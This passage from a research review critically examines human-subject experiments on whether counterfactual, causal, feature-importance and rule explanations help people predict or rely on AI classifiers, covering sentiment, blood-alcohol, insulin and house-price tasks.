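Hase and Bansal describe one item from the counterfactual task for which no kind of explanation raised accuracy. The text classifier had labeled this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Participants had to predict its output for an edited version: "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." The classifier labeled the edited version negative, and 7 of 13 people predicted this correctly after seeing explanations.

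The decision-boundary explanation led to another sentence that the model labeled negative: "A *sappy* film, simple in *link* but *unique* with human events." The explanation and the test sentence both replace "bittersweet" and "rich", but with different words. Only the explanation replaces "form", and only the test sentence replaces "human".

To use the explanation, a reader has to guess whether the model treats "teary" like "sappy" and "vibrant" like "unique", and decide how much of the change in the prediction was due to "link". The margins at each step can help with "link", but they contain no information about "teary", "vibrant" or "devoid". The loan applicant had a similar problem when she tried to predict her friend's decision from a single point on the boundary. Income and debt are ordered, so she could at least assume that a debt of 8 is low enough for approval if 10 is, but a reader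 has no similar rule for inferring how the model treats "teary" from how it treats "sappy".

The other explanations did no better. LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04 and a baseline of 0.91, so a reader would expect no change. Anchor's rule was that the prediction depends on "bittersweet", so it no longer applies once that word is gone. The Prototype explanation was a review of another film, with no words marked as important. In their slides, Hase and Bansal suggest that single words are probably the wrong units for explaining a text classifier.

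LIME and Prototype explanations did seem to help with a different sentence: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and "has" with "looks", among other changes, and the prediction stayed positive. LIME's scores showed that "funny" and "moment" pushed the prediction towards positive, and the edited version kept both words. Correct answers among people who saw LIME or Prototype explanations rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6. These two items were hand-picked and had only a handful of answers each, so they illustrate how an explanation might help or fail, but not how often either happens.

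Hase and Bansal do not report whether decision-boundary explanations helped when the test edit resembled the explained one. That breakdown would be more informative than their average, because the geometry suggests that the benefit should be greatest for similar edits. With random edits, there may have been few close matches, so the average could hide a real benefit in those cases.

### Ratings and accuracy

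Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On text, decision-boundary explanations averaged 3.85, about the same as Anchor's rules and lower than the rest. On tabular data they averaged 4.61, ahead of only Prototype explanations, which averaged 4.20 despite being the only kind with a significant gain in counterfactual simulation. LIME had the highest average on both datasets. Composite explanations came second on tabular data, although accuracy there hardly changed for people who saw them.

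Hase and Bansal checked, answer by answer, whether people were more likely to predict correctly when they had rated the explanation higher. They estimated that moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 changed accuracy by between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points on text, and by between −2.6 and 5.3 on tabular data. A weak link is therefore possible, but even at the upper end of these ranges, people's ratings would be a poor guide to accuracy for a designer choosing between explanations.

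### Later tests of the same kind

Nobody seems to have repeated the decision-boundary part of this experiment, although Hase and Bansal published their code and data. The closest follow-up is *Explain, Edit, and Understand* by Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), who tried to reduce the memory problem. They recruited 173 people online to predict whether a classifier would label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Each participant saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews, rather than studying all the examples first. Explanations appeared only in training, as highlighted words.

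No kind of explanation clearly improved predictions. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, people were right 57.1% of the time without explanations and 56.4% with LIME's highlights. The estimated effect of LIME was zero, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to 5.4 points, which is much narrower than Hase and Bansal's intervals. Even the exact weights of a simple linear classifier made little difference. Forgetting the examples is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that explanations of text classifiers have so little effect on prediction.

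Arora and colleagues did not test decision-boundary explanations, but after each guess they had participants edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its prediction and, if possible, flip it. As participants edited, the screen showed the new prediction and confidence. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the model's output for about 225 different inputs. Many of these sequences of edits must have looked like decision-boundary explanations, except that the participant chose the steps. Yet people's predictions were only slightly better than chance in every group. Since all the groups did the editing, the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse without it.

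However, one group did learn something from its explanations, which were highlights based on a linear model that imitated BERT and a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class. When tested without the explanations, they flipped the prediction on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never seen explanations. But they were no better at guessing the classifier's prediction for a new review. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can pick up a few associations between words and predictions without understanding how the model combines them.

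This is like knowing the slope of a decision boundary but not its position, which is enough to push a review towards "genuine" but not to predict its label. Hase and Bansal's prediction tasks would not detect this partial knowledge, so their participants may have learned more from the decision-boundary explanations than their scores reflect.

Other researchers have used the before-and-after design to test different explanations. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), people could already predict the model well from the reviews alone, which left little room for improvement, and their accuracy hardly changed after they saw explanations. Balancing the test items between the model's right and wrong predictions only partly solves this problem, because readers may make the same mistakes as the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026)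 used language models in place of people and found that some scored above 70% on balanced items when given only the class names.

The most recent versions of the design test language models' explanations of their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models predict how a language model will behave, before and after they see its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses a similar comparison for altered questions, with explanations that are either feature scores put into words or the model's own reasons. Neither includes an explanation that shows a path across a decision boundary. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used Hase and Bansal's results as a benchmark for programs that stand in for participants.

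A repeat of the decision-boundary test would have to be much larger to settle the matter. Reducing the margin from about 12 points to 5 would take roughly six times as much data, or about 45 tests instead of seven or eight, and a wider range of items. The repeat would also need a group that goes through both rounds without explanations, and enough test edits close to the explained ones to show whether people can apply a path to other cases.

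## Experiments that compare groups taught with and without counterfactuals

Hase and Bansal could not separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice, because everyone in their experiment took both rounds. Other researchers have given separate groups different explanations, or none, and then tested everyone on new cases, so that practice affects every group alike. But some people are better at the task than others, so each group has to be fairly large before a difference of a few points is good evidence that the explanations had an effect. In most of these experiments, the "AI" was a formula or a short set of rules that the researchers had written beforehand, so they knew exactly what there was to learn.

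### Why, why not, how to and what if

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, reports the earliest of these experiments. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behavior, gave different groups explanations that answered different questions, and then tested how well people understood the system. For the loan applicant, a *why* explanation would give the reason for the refusal, and a *why-not* explanation would give the reason the lender didn't approve her. A *how-to* explanation would describe what it takes to get approved, and a *what-if* explanation would give the lender's decision if some input were different.

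Lim and colleagues summarize their results as showing that "why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust, while "why-not" explanations led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately. This result is discouraging for contrastive explanations, but some later papers describe it more favorably. Delaney and colleagues write that all four types of explanation improved performance over a control group and that "why-not" explanations did no better than the rest. Warren and colleagues give much the same account, but they identify the "what-if" explanations as the counterfactual ones, while Delaney and colleagues identify the "why-not" explanations. Mark Keane co-wrote both papers. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg, Cremers and colleagues (2021) come closest to the original summary in *Evaluating XAI*, where they say that rules help people most when they explain why a system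 did something rather than why it didn't do something else.

A why-not explanation is contrastive, but it doesn't have to give an alternative value that would have changed the decision. So we can't tell from Lim and colleagues' why-not result whether a concrete alternative such as "with an income of 50" would help. The result does cast doubt on the idea that people learn more from an explanation just because it mentions the output they didn't get.

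### Knowing which feature mattered

Van der Waa and colleagues tested contrastive explanations on a made-up system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The system followed six rules, each with its own threshold. One rule lowered the dose if the person planned more than 17 minutes of exercise, and another raised it if the temperature was above 26°C. Three other factors, including mood and caffeine, did not affect the advice.

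In the first of two experiments, 45 people without diabetes studied 18 situations, each described by three factors, along with the system's advice. One group also saw contrastive rules, which gave the condition that separated the actual advice from the alternative. Another group saw contrastive examples of earlier situations, and a third saw no explanations. All three groups then predicted the advice for 30 new situations, without explanations, and picked the factor they thought was decisive.

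People who had studied the rules were better than both other groups at picking the decisive factor (*p* < .001), but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (*p* = .264). The second result is odd because each factor pushed the dose in only one direction, so anyone who knew, for example, that temperature was decisive and that heat increases the dose also knew the advice. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations were too intuitive. The group without explanations picked the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing, so it may also have predicted the advice well enough to leave little room for improvement. However, most people who had seen explanations said they found it hard to apply them to new situations.

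The groups were also small, with about 15 people each. By a standard calculation, two groups of that size have to differ by about one standard deviation for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Readers also can't work out the size of the effect on prediction, because van der Waa and colleagues report the same test statistic (*F* = 14.816) for both measures. That value fits the result for picking factors but can't be right for prediction, where *p* is .264. The safest conclusion is that people can learn which feature mattered without their predictions measurably improving. Similarly, Arora and colleagues' participants learned which words to change in a hotel review but not how to predict its label.

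A more recent experiment, *Rules or Weights?* (2026), gives some reason to think that people have trouble remembering rules. Participants predicted outputs for data on mushrooms and on wine quality, sometimes with an explanation in view and sometimes without. Seeing the explanation significantly improved predictions on both datasets for people given rules, but made no significant difference for people given feature weights. Even so, rules were more useful than weights on the mushroom data when people could see them, with 78.7% of predictions correct compared with 65.6%. The experiment had no counterfactual group, but a counterfactual seems closer to a rule than to a weight in how hard it is to remember, since a reader has to remember a particular value, and perhaps the case it came from, to use it later.

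### The blood-alcohol app

Warren and colleagues designed their 2022 experiment to compare counterfactual explanations with both causal explanations and no explanation at all. They recruited 127 people online to learn about SafeLimit, an imaginary app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: the number of drinks (called units), the time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. It relied on the Widmark equation, which in its usual form is

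$$\text{blood alcohol} = 100 \times \frac{A}{rW} - \beta t$$

where *A* is the weight of alcohol drunk, *W* is body weight in the same units, and *t* is the time in hours. The body clears alcohol at a rate β of about 0.015 percentage points per hour. The constant *r* is about 0.68 for men and 0.55 for women, so the same drinks produce a higher level in a woman. With these values, a person weighing 70 kg who has had four drinks of 14 grams each over three hours comes out at about 0.10% if she is a woman and 0.07% if he is a man. The limit in the experiment was 0.08%.

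The formula is simple, but its decision boundary isn't flat. One more drink adds about 0.05 points for a 50 kg woman and 0.02 for a 90 kg man, so someone who learns one drink's effect on one person can't apply the same amount to everybody.

To make the cases, Warren and colleagues generated 2,000 imaginary drinkers and picked one at random. They changed a single feature in steps of one unit, 15 minutes or 15 kg until the app's decision flipped. For gender and stomach, which had only two values, they switched to the other value. If this didn't flip the decision, they picked another drinker and tried again. They ended up with 80 drinkers, 16 for each feature, half over the limit and half under.

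The experiment had two phases of 40 cases each. In the training phase, people judged whether each drinker was over or under the limit and then saw the right answer. The 41 people in the counterfactual group also read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. The 43 in the causal group read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units," and the 43 in the control group read only "John is over the limit." In the test phase, everyone judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations. Half of each group trained on one set of drinkers and took the test on the other, and the other half did the reverse, so an easier set could not favor one phase.

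The table gives the results. Accuracy is the average over both phases, and the two ratings are totals for eight questions, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Group | People | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations had an explanation effect of 4.6 percentage points (*p* = .003), or a little under two more right answers in every 40. This gain is small in practical terms but looks larger relative to the variation between people. Warren and colleagues give the standardized difference as 0.22, but their reported means and standard deviations imply a value nearer 0.6. The causal group scored between the control and counterfactual groups and did not differ significantly from either (*p* = .186 and *p* = .245, respectively).

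The experiment therefore provides decent evidence that counterfactuals were better than no explanation, but it doesn't show that they were better than naming the feature. Warren and colleagues say the same in their abstract. Delaney and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as having found that counterfactuals improved understanding compared with causal explanations as well as with no explanation. Warren and colleagues do report a significant trend across the three groups, with the counterfactual group highest and the control group lowest. But such a trend can be significant because those two groups differ, even if the counterfactual and causal groups do not.

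The results also don't show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good. A rough 95% interval for the advantage of counterfactuals over causal explanations, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from −1.5 to 5.9 points. If the true advantage is the 2.2 points that Warren and colleagues observed, an experiment would need more than 200 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. An advantage of that size would make sense, because the alternative value in a counterfactual helps only when a prediction depends on where the threshold is. Weight changed in steps of 15 kg, so the alternative value could be well past the threshold.

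The "Don't know" button might account for some of the counterfactual group's gain over the control group. People read on the practice screen that "Don't know" was incorrect, and accuracy was the proportion of correct answers. If the counterfactual group pressed the button on about 9% fewer of the cases and guessed instead, its accuracy would rise by about 4.6 points without any learning. The averages aren't enough to tell whether this happened, but Warren and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could check.

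### What lasted into the test

Across the three groups, people did better in the test phase than in the training phase. Warren and colleagues had expected the opposite, since explanations were available during training. Their reasoning seems mistaken, because people made each training judgment before they saw the explanation for it, so the explanation could help only with later cases. Both scores therefore measure what people had learned so far.

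The gap between the groups was about the same in both phases, with no significant interaction between explanation and phase (*p* = .47). The counterfactual group's advantage therefore seems to have lasted after the explanations were removed. The evidence for this is indirect, because the comparison with *p* = .003 pools both phases, and a test with about 42 people per group could have missed a modest change in the gap.

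The missing interaction also gives reason to doubt that each counterfactual taught people a little more than a causal explanation or a plain description. The groups should have been level at the start of training, when nobody had read any explanations. If counterfactuals had taught more each time, the gap should have been wider in the test, after 40 explanations, than on average during training, but there was no sign that it widened. Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals raised accuracy in both phases without causing learning from one to the next. People may have got most of the benefit from the first few explanations, or counterfactuals may have made them readier to commit to an answer, which would also produce a steady gap.

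Between the phases, all three groups became more accurate on cases about the two *categorical* features (gender and stomach), which take one of a fixed set of values. Their accuracy did not rise significantly on the three *continuous* features (units, time and weight), which are amounts. Explanations made no significant difference to this pattern, so Warren and colleagues attributed it to experience with the cases.

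### Categories and amounts

Warren and colleagues conclude that people find explanations about categorical features easier to understand. They suggest that the number of possible values matters more than whether a feature is a category or an amount. Gender and stomach had two values each, while weight had 36 and time had 60. People did better on units, which had only a few values, than on weight or time. They recommend that programs choose counterfactuals with categorical features when possible. Warren, Smyth and Keane later presented such a method in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*.

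The way they chose the cases suggests another explanation. They kept a drinker as a gender case only if switching the gender flipped the decision. Since the formula gives women a higher blood-alcohol level than men for the same drinks, every woman in a gender case must have been over the limit and every man under it. Otherwise the switch would have moved the drinker further from the limit. Someone who had learned only "women over, men under" could have answered every gender case correctly. If an empty stomach always raises the level, a similar rule would have worked for the stomach cases.

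There was no such shortcut for amounts. Of two people who have each had four drinks, one may be over the limit and would be under it with three, while the other may be under it and would be over with five. A participant therefore has to consider the number of drinks together with body weight, time, gender and food, and a single counterfactual does little to teach that kind of trade-off. So people may have done better on gender and stomach because those cases were easier, not because categorical explanations are easier to understand.

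The test phase would have made the shortcut easier to use, because each item named the feature to consider: "Given this person's WEIGHT, please make a judgment about their blood alcohol level." A participant who vaguely expected alcohol to affect women more would know to apply that expectation on seeing the word "GENDER." Warren and colleagues describe no such prompt in the training phase. If there was none, some of the improvement on gender and stomach may have come from the prompt rather than from learning.

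The prompt also makes it harder to tell how much people learned from the explanations. A causal explanation mainly identifies the feature that mattered, and the test revealed that feature to all three groups. Without the prompt, the control group might have done worse and the explanations might have had a larger effect. People dealing with a real system get no prompt and have to work out for themselves which feature matters, so they may do less well than these participants did.

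Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) reported this experiment in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems*, along with a second one on 211 people in which they turned continuous features into categories. People were more accurate on the converted features, and the earlier results for counterfactual and causal explanations held up. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on something peculiar about gender or food, but this alone doesn't remove the worry about how the cases were chosen. If a drinker's weight is either "light" or "heavy" and switching it has to flip the decision, every drinker labelled "light" in a weight case will be over the limit. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would have to include cases in which switching the category doesn't change the decision, so that people couldn't answer from the category alone.

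### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

Participants' prior knowledge about drinking may have helped them in these experiments. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, examined this by pairing the alcohol task with an unfamiliar one about whether a chemical is safe. Their four experiments included 731 people in total, about 180 in each.

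Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) reran the first experiment with language models in place of people, and *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* describes the original procedure. Participants saw 16 cases, each with the AI's decision and either a counterfactual or a causal explanation, and rated how helpful the explanation was. They then predicted the AI's decisions for 16 new cases without explanations and rated their confidence. The alcohol cases had the same five features as in Warren and colleagues' experiment. The chemical cases had five measures that few people would know how to weigh, such as pH, an occupational exposure limit and an air-pollution rating.

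The experiment compared counterfactual with causal explanations in both domains. People rated counterfactuals as more helpful, but they did not predict the AI's decisions more accurately after reading them than after reading causal explanations. This agrees with Warren and colleagues' results for the same comparison. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind improved predictions.

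In another experiment, Celar and Byrne asked people to make their own decisions about the cases instead of predicting the AI's. The counterfactual group was more accurate than the causal group this time, but it's unclear why the results differed. The AI was always right in both experiments, so "Is this person over the limit?" and "Will the app say that this person is over the limit?" had the same correct answer. Perhaps people think harder about how the features matter when they have to decide for themselves, and counterfactuals help them do so. But counterfactuals could have had the same modest advantage in both experiments, even though the difference was significant in only one. Showing that the task matters would require comparing the two advantages directly.

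The other two experiments used an AI that made wrong decisions. Celar's doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, reports that counterfactuals then lost their advantage even when people made their own decisions. That makes sense if people learn from explanations, since an explanation of a wrong decision would mislead them about the right one. But someone predicting a faulty AI needs to learn how it goes wrong, and counterfactuals had no advantage for that task either.

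People were also more accurate about alcohol than about chemicals, but only when the AI's decisions were correct. They were probably relying on what they already knew about drinking, which doesn't help when the AI is wrong. If the advantage had come from finding the explanations easier to follow in a familiar domain, it should have helped them predict the AI's errors too. A score on a familiar task with an AI that is always correct is therefore weak evidence of how well people have learned the AI's rule. Warren and colleagues' comparisons between groups are more reliable than the scores themselves, because all three groups brought the same kind of knowledge to the task.

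*Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (Dai et al., 2022) reports two experiments with 243 people. Some participants reasoned from causes to an outcome (prediction), and others from an outcome to its causes (diagnosis). The first experiment used a system that forecasts grass growth on dairy farms. The second set the same kind of problem on an alien planet, so that participants could not draw on experience. People were more accurate at diagnosis than at prediction. Counterfactual explanations, which describe how things could have turned out differently, helped them no more than explanations of how things could turn out differently in future.

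For a loan, prediction would mean judging whether the lender will approve someone with a given income and debt. Diagnosis would mean judging from a refusal whether the applicant's debt was probably high. Dai and colleagues found that counterfactuals had no special advantage for diagnosis, even though explanations that start from an outcome and look back at its causes might be expected to suit it best. Their result is also a reason for caution when comparing scores across experiments, since people can appear to understand a system better merely because the question runs in the easier direction.

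### Preferring an explanation and learning from it

People do not necessarily learn most from the explanations they like best, so designers cannot choose between explanations by ratings alone. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group (*p* = .002) and trusted the app more (*p* < .001), but was not significantly more accurate. Causal explanations ranked between counterfactuals and the control for accuracy but last for satisfaction and trust. People rated them below the control, which only stated that John was over the limit, but this difference was not significant.

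People in the causal group may have had good reason to be dissatisfied, because "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" leaves open how many units would have been all right, a question that a bare statement doesn't raise. But the satisfaction scale also covered whether people understood from the explanation how the app worked, and a designer who relied on the causal group's ratings would have discarded explanations that did no measurable harm and may have helped a little.

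In this study, people who read counterfactuals were the most accurate and the most satisfied. They didn't rate counterfactuals significantly higher than the control group rated its descriptions, so there is little sign that counterfactuals inflated people's opinion of the app. Van der Waa and colleagues' insulin study found a more worrying pattern. People who had studied contrastive rules rated their own understanding of the system higher than people who had seen no explanations did (*p* = .001), but they didn't predict its advice significantly better. Across all 44 or 45 participants, the correlation between people's perceived understanding of the system and their accuracy in predicting its advice was −.007.

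In Van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment, with 45 new participants, the system now gave wrong advice a third of the time, and people found out during the learning phase which advice was wrong. In the test they saw new advice, with or without an explanation, and chose a dose. People who saw either kind of contrastive explanation followed the advice more often than people who saw none, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The increase in following advice was only just significant for rules (*p* = .049) and depended on leaving out one participant. An explanation can apparently make advice more persuasive without helping people tell when it's wrong.

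Celar and Byrne's participants likewise judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but did not predict the AI any better with them. In a talk on this line of research, *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, Byrne describes people's preferences as not fully aligned with their accuracy. That seems right. These experiments don't suggest that people prefer misleading explanations, but their preference for counterfactuals is much larger and more reliable than any advantage counterfactuals have over causal explanations in teaching them to predict.

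### Harder questions and less orderly systems

Van der Waa, Warren, Celar and their colleagues used forward simulation to test whether people could predict a system. Counterfactual simulation, where people judge the effect of an edit, appears to be harder. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people a system's rules and asked both kinds of question. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people took longer over the counterfactual questions, found them more difficult and got fewer right.

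The explanations in that experiment were the rules themselves, so it didn't test whether counterfactual *explanations* are hard to understand. It shows that people can struggle to work out what a change would do even when they have the complete rules. They need to apply the rules only once to predict an output, but to judge whether an edit makes a difference, they may apply them to both versions and compare the answers, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Hase and Bansal's participants, who didn't have the rules, were also less accurate on counterfactual questions than on forward ones before they saw any explanations.

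Counterfactual explanations might help people most with counterfactual questions. The explanation "With an income of 50 instead of 40, you would have got the loan" answers one such question. None of the experiments with SafeLimit asked participants what would have happened if a drinker had had one drink fewer, so they may have missed this benefit.

The systems in these experiments were also unusually easy to explain. With SafeLimit, an extra drink never lowers the level, and extra weight never raises it. Van der Waa and colleagues' rules each pushed the dose in one direction, and the researchers chose the relevant factor and wrote the explanations by hand. Common sense is enough to predict much of what such systems do, so a counterfactual mostly confirms what people already expect. A trained classifier, however, may have learned from a quirk in the data to approve an applicant *because* her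 debt is slightly higher. A counterfactual could then be more valuable than it was for SafeLimit, by correcting a reader's false assumption, or it could lead the reader to generalize from the quirk. Experiments on systems that follow common sense can't show which happens more often.

Warren and colleagues also avoided some difficulties by the way they chose cases. They dropped any drinker whose decision they couldn't flip by changing the chosen feature, so every explanation changed exactly one feature. A classifier with dozens of features may have no single change that flips a given decision, and then its counterfactuals will be longer and harder to remember. But the selection also made the task harder than real life, where many drinkers are so far over the limit, or have drunk so little, that changing one feature wouldn't reverse the decision. People would probably have scored well above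 64% on a random sample of real drinkers, with or without explanations.

Each explanation in these experiments covered just one case, so people had to combine up to 40 explanations on their own. Later experiments have tried explanations that each cover a group of similar cases. The comparison groups saw causal explanations, examples or nothing, but not feature-importance scores. Designers therefore can't use the advantage of about 5 points over no explanation to decide whether to show people a counterfactual or a list of those scores.

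## Counterfactuals compared with feature-importance scores on the same task

To choose between a counterfactual and a list of feature scores, a designer needs an experiment that gives each to a different group of people for the same model. Only a few such experiments exist. In most of them, people made decisions with the AI's advice rather than predicting what the AI would do, and Buçinca and colleagues found that results on one kind of task did not predict results on the other. A recent experiment on house prices had the same people do both tasks.

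### House prices and four groups

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, recruited 236 people online in early 2025 to estimate house prices with the help of an AI. The researchers trained the AI, a random forest (which averages the outputs of many decision trees), on synthetic records based on the Dutch housing market, using ten features such as living area, garden size and year of construction. It accounted for about 77% of the variation in the prices of houses it had not been trained on, but participants did not know this.

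According to the methods section, Röber and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The control group saw no explanations, and the other groups each saw one kind: SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Everyone completed the same three blocks of tasks, but comparisons between explanations are between different people, with an average of 59 in each group. The abstract instead describes a within-subjects design, which would mean that each person saw every kind of explanation.

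The AI predicted a price instead of a class, so it had no decision boundary. In place of a boundary, Röber and colleagues used a €50,000 drop in the predicted price, and each counterfactual showed a change that would produce it. Suppose the AI values a house with 120 m² of living area at €400,000. A point counterfactual might be, "With 100 m² instead of 120, the AI would have predicted €350,000." A reader can work out a rate of €2,500 per square meter from this and try it on similar houses, so she learns more than she would from a point counterfactual for a loan. The rate is approximate, since a random forest's predictions move in steps, and it is harder to work out when several features change at once.

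An interval counterfactual for the same house might give a range of 85 to 100 m². The program that produced these ranges searches for a region of inputs that all have the desired prediction. Röber and colleagues fixed the width of the region in advance, at 10% of each feature's range, so the ends of an interval don't show where the AI's prediction would change back. For living area, a range also seems to add little, because most people would assume that if 100 m² lowers the price by €50,000, then 90 m² lowers it by at least as much. Ranges should be more informative for features with a less obvious direction, such as the year of construction.

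Both kinds of counterfactual left three features unchanged: the postal area, whether the house was energy-efficient, and whether it was a listed monument. People in the counterfactual groups therefore never saw an explanation of how location affected the price, whereas SHAP can assign a score to all ten features.

### Estimating the price with the AI's answer in view

In the first block, people estimated the true prices of 20 houses. For each house, they saw its features, the AI's predicted price and their group's explanation, if it had one. After each estimate, they learned the true price.

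The table shows how the groups' errors differed, in standard deviations of the error after a statistical transformation. A negative number means the first group named made smaller errors. The first three rows are the reported results, adjusted for gender, education and age. The last three are rough calculations from those results and assume the groups were the same size.

| Comparison | Difference in error | *p* |
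|---|---|---|
| Importance scores and control | −0.097 | .163 |
| Point counterfactuals and control | −0.123 | .079 |
| Interval counterfactuals and control | −0.164 | < .05 |
| Point counterfactuals and importance scores | −0.026 | about .7 |
| Interval and point counterfactuals | −0.041 | about .6 |
| Interval counterfactuals and importance scores | −0.067 | about .3 |

Only the interval group did significantly better than the control group, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The evidence for this difference is modest, since its *p*-value works out at about .02 and a strict correction for comparing three groups with the control would require a value below .017.

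Röber and colleagues treat a smaller error in this block as a sign of better "model understanding", but people could have reduced their errors without understanding the AI. Copying the AI's price in the first block would probably have worked well, since people in the third block tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI.

Two other results fit this account. The interval group later chose to rely on the AI more often than the control group did. Men also made larger errors than women and relied on the AI less. Röber and colleagues suggest that women understood the model better and therefore trusted it more. But women would also have made smaller errors if they had merely stayed closer to the AI's prices. One way to tell would be to compare people's estimates with the AI's price when the AI was badly wrong. People who understood the AI, unlike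 those deferring to it, should then have moved away from its price.

The methods section is also slightly ambiguous about how the program chose the counterfactuals. It first sets the target at €50,000 below the house's true price and then, in the next sentence, at €50,000 below the AI's prediction. The second target makes more sense for explaining the AI. If the program used the first, the size of the change could have given both counterfactual groups a hint about the true price they were trying to estimate.

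### Predicting the AI's answer

The second block tested simulatability. People saw the features of another 20 houses, without the AI's prediction or an explanation, and estimated each house's true price and the price the AI would predict. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate.

This was close to a transfer test, because people couldn't see an explanation while making a prediction. But after each house, they saw the true price, the AI's prediction and their group's explanation, so they could keep learning throughout the block. By the last house, each person in an explanation group had seen 39 explanations. If the explanations had taught people much about the AI, the benefit would have had plenty of time to appear.

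The control group was learning too, since it saw the AI's predictions for the same number of houses. Participants may also not have treated guessing the AI's prediction and estimating the price as separate questions. Someone who doesn't know where the AI goes wrong has no better guess at its prediction than their own estimate. If many participants entered similar numbers for both, the test mostly measured how well they could value a house. A better test would include more houses that the AI greatly overvalues or undervalues, much as Hase and Bansal balanced right and wrong predictions.

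Röber and colleagues conclude that explanations may help people interpret individual predictions without enabling them to replicate the AI's decisions. They also suggest that the task was complex for an online study. It was also long. Participants worked through 70 houses in about 25 minutes on average and were paid £1.50. Some probably stopped reading the explanations carefully, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

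### Choosing whether to rely on the AI

In the third block, people decided for each of 30 houses whether they or the AI should estimate the price. They started with a score of 100 and lost points in proportion to the error of whichever estimate they chose. A higher final score gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

When all ten features were visible, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group (*p* < .01), but people who had seen point counterfactuals or SHAP scores did not. The coefficient for the interval group was 3.989, which multiplies a person's odds of choosing the AI by about 54. This does not mean that people in the interval group chose the AI 54 times as often. A regression of this kind can give very large odds when many people choose the same option nearly every time.

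Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features for half of the houses. For those houses, all four groups relied on the AI well over half the time, and none of the explanation groups differed significantly from the control. People apparently became more willing to use the AI when they had less information themselves, whatever explanations they had seen.

Relying on the AI was sensible on average, so the interval group was not wrong to do so. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, which they acknowledge would be necessary to find out whether people's trust was warranted. Participants in Van der Waa and colleagues' study also followed an AI's advice more often after seeing explanations, but did not make significantly better decisions.

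### Why a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ

The discussion section reports no statistically significant differences between explanation types, and the results support this. They do not support the abstract's claim that they "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types."

The conflict arises because each *p*-value comes from comparing one explanation group with the control group. In the first block, each estimate had a standard error of about 0.07, so a group had to beat the control by about 0.14 to reach *p* < .05. The interval group's 0.164 was just above this threshold and the point group's 0.123 was just below it. The difference between them, 0.041, is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. Testing whether intervals are better than points requires comparing those two groups directly, and the rough calculation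 for that comparison gives a *p*-value of about .6.

A slightly different sample could easily have reversed which explanation had a significant effect. If both explanations had the same true effect of 0.14, each would have about an even chance of reaching significance, and about a third of the time only one would. A reader who relied on significance alone would then wrongly conclude that one explanation was better.

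All three comparisons also used the same control group. If the people in it happened to be unusually poor at valuing houses, every explanation would look more helpful than it was. This could push one of the three estimates over the threshold, but it would not change the differences between the explanations.

The experiment also doesn't show that the explanations are equally good. A rough 95% interval for the difference between point counterfactuals and SHAP scores runs from an advantage of 0.16 for the counterfactuals to an advantage of 0.11 for the scores. Either could be a worthwhile improvement compared with the other effects in this experiment. An experiment of this design would need about 13,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the observed difference of 0.026, and about 2,000 to have the same chance of detecting the larger difference of 0.067 between intervals and scores.

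These calculations use people's estimates of the true price, made while they could see the AI's prediction. Even if one type of explanation reliably improved those estimates more than the other, it might not be better at helping people predict the AI's output.

### Reoffending and forest cover

Five years earlier, Wang and Yin (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, testing five groups on each of two tasks. In one, 782 people judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether the main tree species in an area of forest was spruce or fir. Wang and Yin chose tasks that differed in how much people thought they knew about them. In a pilot study, 83% of participants reported more prior knowledge of one task than the other, and reoffending was the more familiar.

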